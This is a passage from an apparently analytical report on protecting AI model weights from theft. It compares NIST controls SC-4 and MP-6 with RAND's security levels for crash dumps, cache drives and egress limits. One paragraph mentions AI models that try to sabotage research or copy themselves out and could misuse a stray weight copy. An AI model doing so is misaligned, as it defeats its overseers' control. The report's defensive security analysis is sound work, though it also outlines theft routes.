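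An accelerator that passes one user's weights to the next user's job would clearly violate SC-4, as would the local memory leak that Trail of Bits found. But SC-4 does not cover nominally deleted data or components with only one user or role, so it might not apply to a server that runs a single model under a single account. It would apply to a research cluster where some users are allowed to run jobs but not to open the weight files.

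MP-6 requires an organisation to sanitize storage media before disposing of them, letting them leave its control or releasing them for reuse. It applies at every baseline and to both fixed and removable media, according to myctrl.tools' *MP-6 Media Sanitization*. At the high baseline, the organisation must also track and verify each sanitization and test the equipment, according to Open Security Architecture. RAND recommends FedRAMP High's controls at SL4, and Cloudaware's *MP-6 Media Sanitization (L)(M)(H)* shows that FedRAMP High specifies the sanitization methods in NIST's SP 800-88.

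Neither control requires anyone to remove a dump from a server that stays in use. The table compares them with RAND's SL2 rule on copies.

| Incidental copy | SC-4 | MP-6 | RAND's SL2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in accelerator memory when another user's job starts | Applies | Does not fit well | Unclear, since there is no file |
| Core dump on a running server | Does not apply to a file still in use | Applies only when the drive leaves or changes hands | Applies |
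| Deleted checkpoint still in a drive's flash memory | Excluded | Applies when the drive leaves or changes hands | Unclear, since a search cannot find it |
| Server sent away for repair with its drives | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |

MP-6 is also ambiguous about a drive that stays in the same server between two jobs. An organisation could count the second job as reuse and clear the drive, or decide that the drive was never released and not clear it. The control lets the organisation choose the media and methods, so two companies could both comply while treating their cache drives very differently.

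### What the laboratories have committed to

AI companies promise in their safety policies to strengthen security as models become more capable. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies did not yet define concrete plans for security measures. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights.

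Security staff from the laboratories also contributed to the SL5 standard. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but state that being listed does not imply endorsing the whole document. None of this commits a company to a particular crash-dump setting, and a general promise to meet a security level would not show whether a crashed server writes its memory to disk.

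### Does a limit at the boundary make stray copies tolerable?

Limiting how fast data can leave a cluster slows the theft of weights from every copy inside it, including copies that a search would miss. Supporters of such a limit can argue that looking for every copy may therefore be unnecessary. Critics reply that a stray copy defeats a guarded interface, because someone can read the copy without going through the interface's checks. RAND leans towards the critics, warning that a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Neither RAND nor the SL5 standard argues that a limit on outgoing data excuses stray copies.

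The limit works best against a remote intruder. It allows only 3.2 KB per second, shared with all legitimate traffic, so a thief who found a perfect dump would need years to send it out. Sending out the official weight file would be little faster, so the stray copy adds little to the risk of theft over the network.

That conclusion assumes that the boundary has no gaps, but an expert told RAND that tests of classified networks, which should have no internet connection, detect unintended communications about 300 times a year. It also assumes that the thief needs the whole model. Someone who already has an earlier version needs only the changes, and some reinforcement learning leaves up to 92% of the stored weights unchanged. For a model with one trillion parameters, the remaining 8% would take up 160 GB at two bytes each, plus a record of their positions. A company that has adapted a public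 model is exposed in the same way, since the thief can download the original.

The boundary matters less when another job on the same machine reads the leftover weights, because the reader may not need to take them anywhere. A researcher who is allowed to use the cluster's accelerators but not the model could load a leftover checkpoint and run it there. No interface would log the requests or refuse the harmful ones, and the researcher could retrain the copy to remove its restrictions. RAND's SL3 rules out any unmonitored way of using a highly capable model. Thiergart and colleagues also include AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out among the threats, and such a model could misuse a stray copy in the same way.

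Removing crash dumps protects less against an administrator, who can often read the official copy of the weights too. A hardware limit helps because an administrator cannot change it with a command. But an administrator with access to the building could remove a drive, and only physical controls would prevent that. The SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present in the secure area at all times.

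A limit on network traffic offers no protection against someone who handles a discarded drive. A 7.68 TB cache drive has room for three complete copies of a 2 TB model. RAND's SL5 allowance also covers drives, and an uncleared drive of this size would be about 150 times the monthly total. At lower levels, protection depends on encryption and on someone applying MP-6 before the drive leaves. Much the same applies to dumps sent to a supplier's support team on a drive. If dumps are sent over the network instead, the SL4 limit would delay even harmless files. The 261 MB dump that a user described on NVIDIA's forum would take most of a day to send.

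The critics have the stronger case overall, and RAND's own test of layered security supports them. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to protect the weights if all the others fail. It treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. An organisation that tolerates stray copies because it has a boundary limit loses the interface as an independent layer. The limit is still valuable as protection against copies that a search misses.

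The SL5 standard's boundary is also of limited use for the machines most likely to hold a complete model. Its network has no publicly accessible systems, because the task force expects the most capable models to be valuable mainly for a company's internal research. A company that serves a model to the public would need a much higher output limit, which would give every copy inside the boundary less protection.

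### What engineers would lose without dumps

A complete ban on dumps would be simple to state and check, but it would make some failures harder to fix. This drawback is smaller than one would expect from the number of failures, because software bugs caused only about 13% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, and hardware faults seldom produce a GPU dump.

Those bugs can still be expensive. If a job on 16,384 GPUs stood idle for an extra hour at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the operator would lose about $33,000. A bug that recurs for days because nobody can find its cause would cost far more.

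Most of this burden is avoidable, because engineers seldom need the weights. By default, an operator could allow only GPU dumps without global memory, as You recommends, and require two people to approve any dump that includes weights. Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorisation for operations on weights, and suggest processing results inside the enclave so that less data has to leave. Similarly, an approved program inside the enclave could extract the list of function calls from a full dump, export only that list and delete the rest.

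Such rules are hardest to keep in an emergency. RAND's SL5 allows no exception for debugging, even if a critical service is down and connecting an outside device would help to fix it. This strictness guards against an attack RAND describes, in which attackers disrupt an important service in the hope that engineers will bypass the defences to restore it. An operator who turns on full dumps whenever a service keeps crashing would give an attacker a motive to crash it.

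Faults that only the chip's manufacturer can diagnose are the hardest. RAND's SL4 never allows third parties access to the weights, so the operator could not send a full dump or let a visiting engineer open one. The operator could instead try to reproduce the fault with random numbers in place of the weights and send the resulting dump. This would work for many memory errors, which depend on the size and position of the data, but not for a fault that appears only with particular values.
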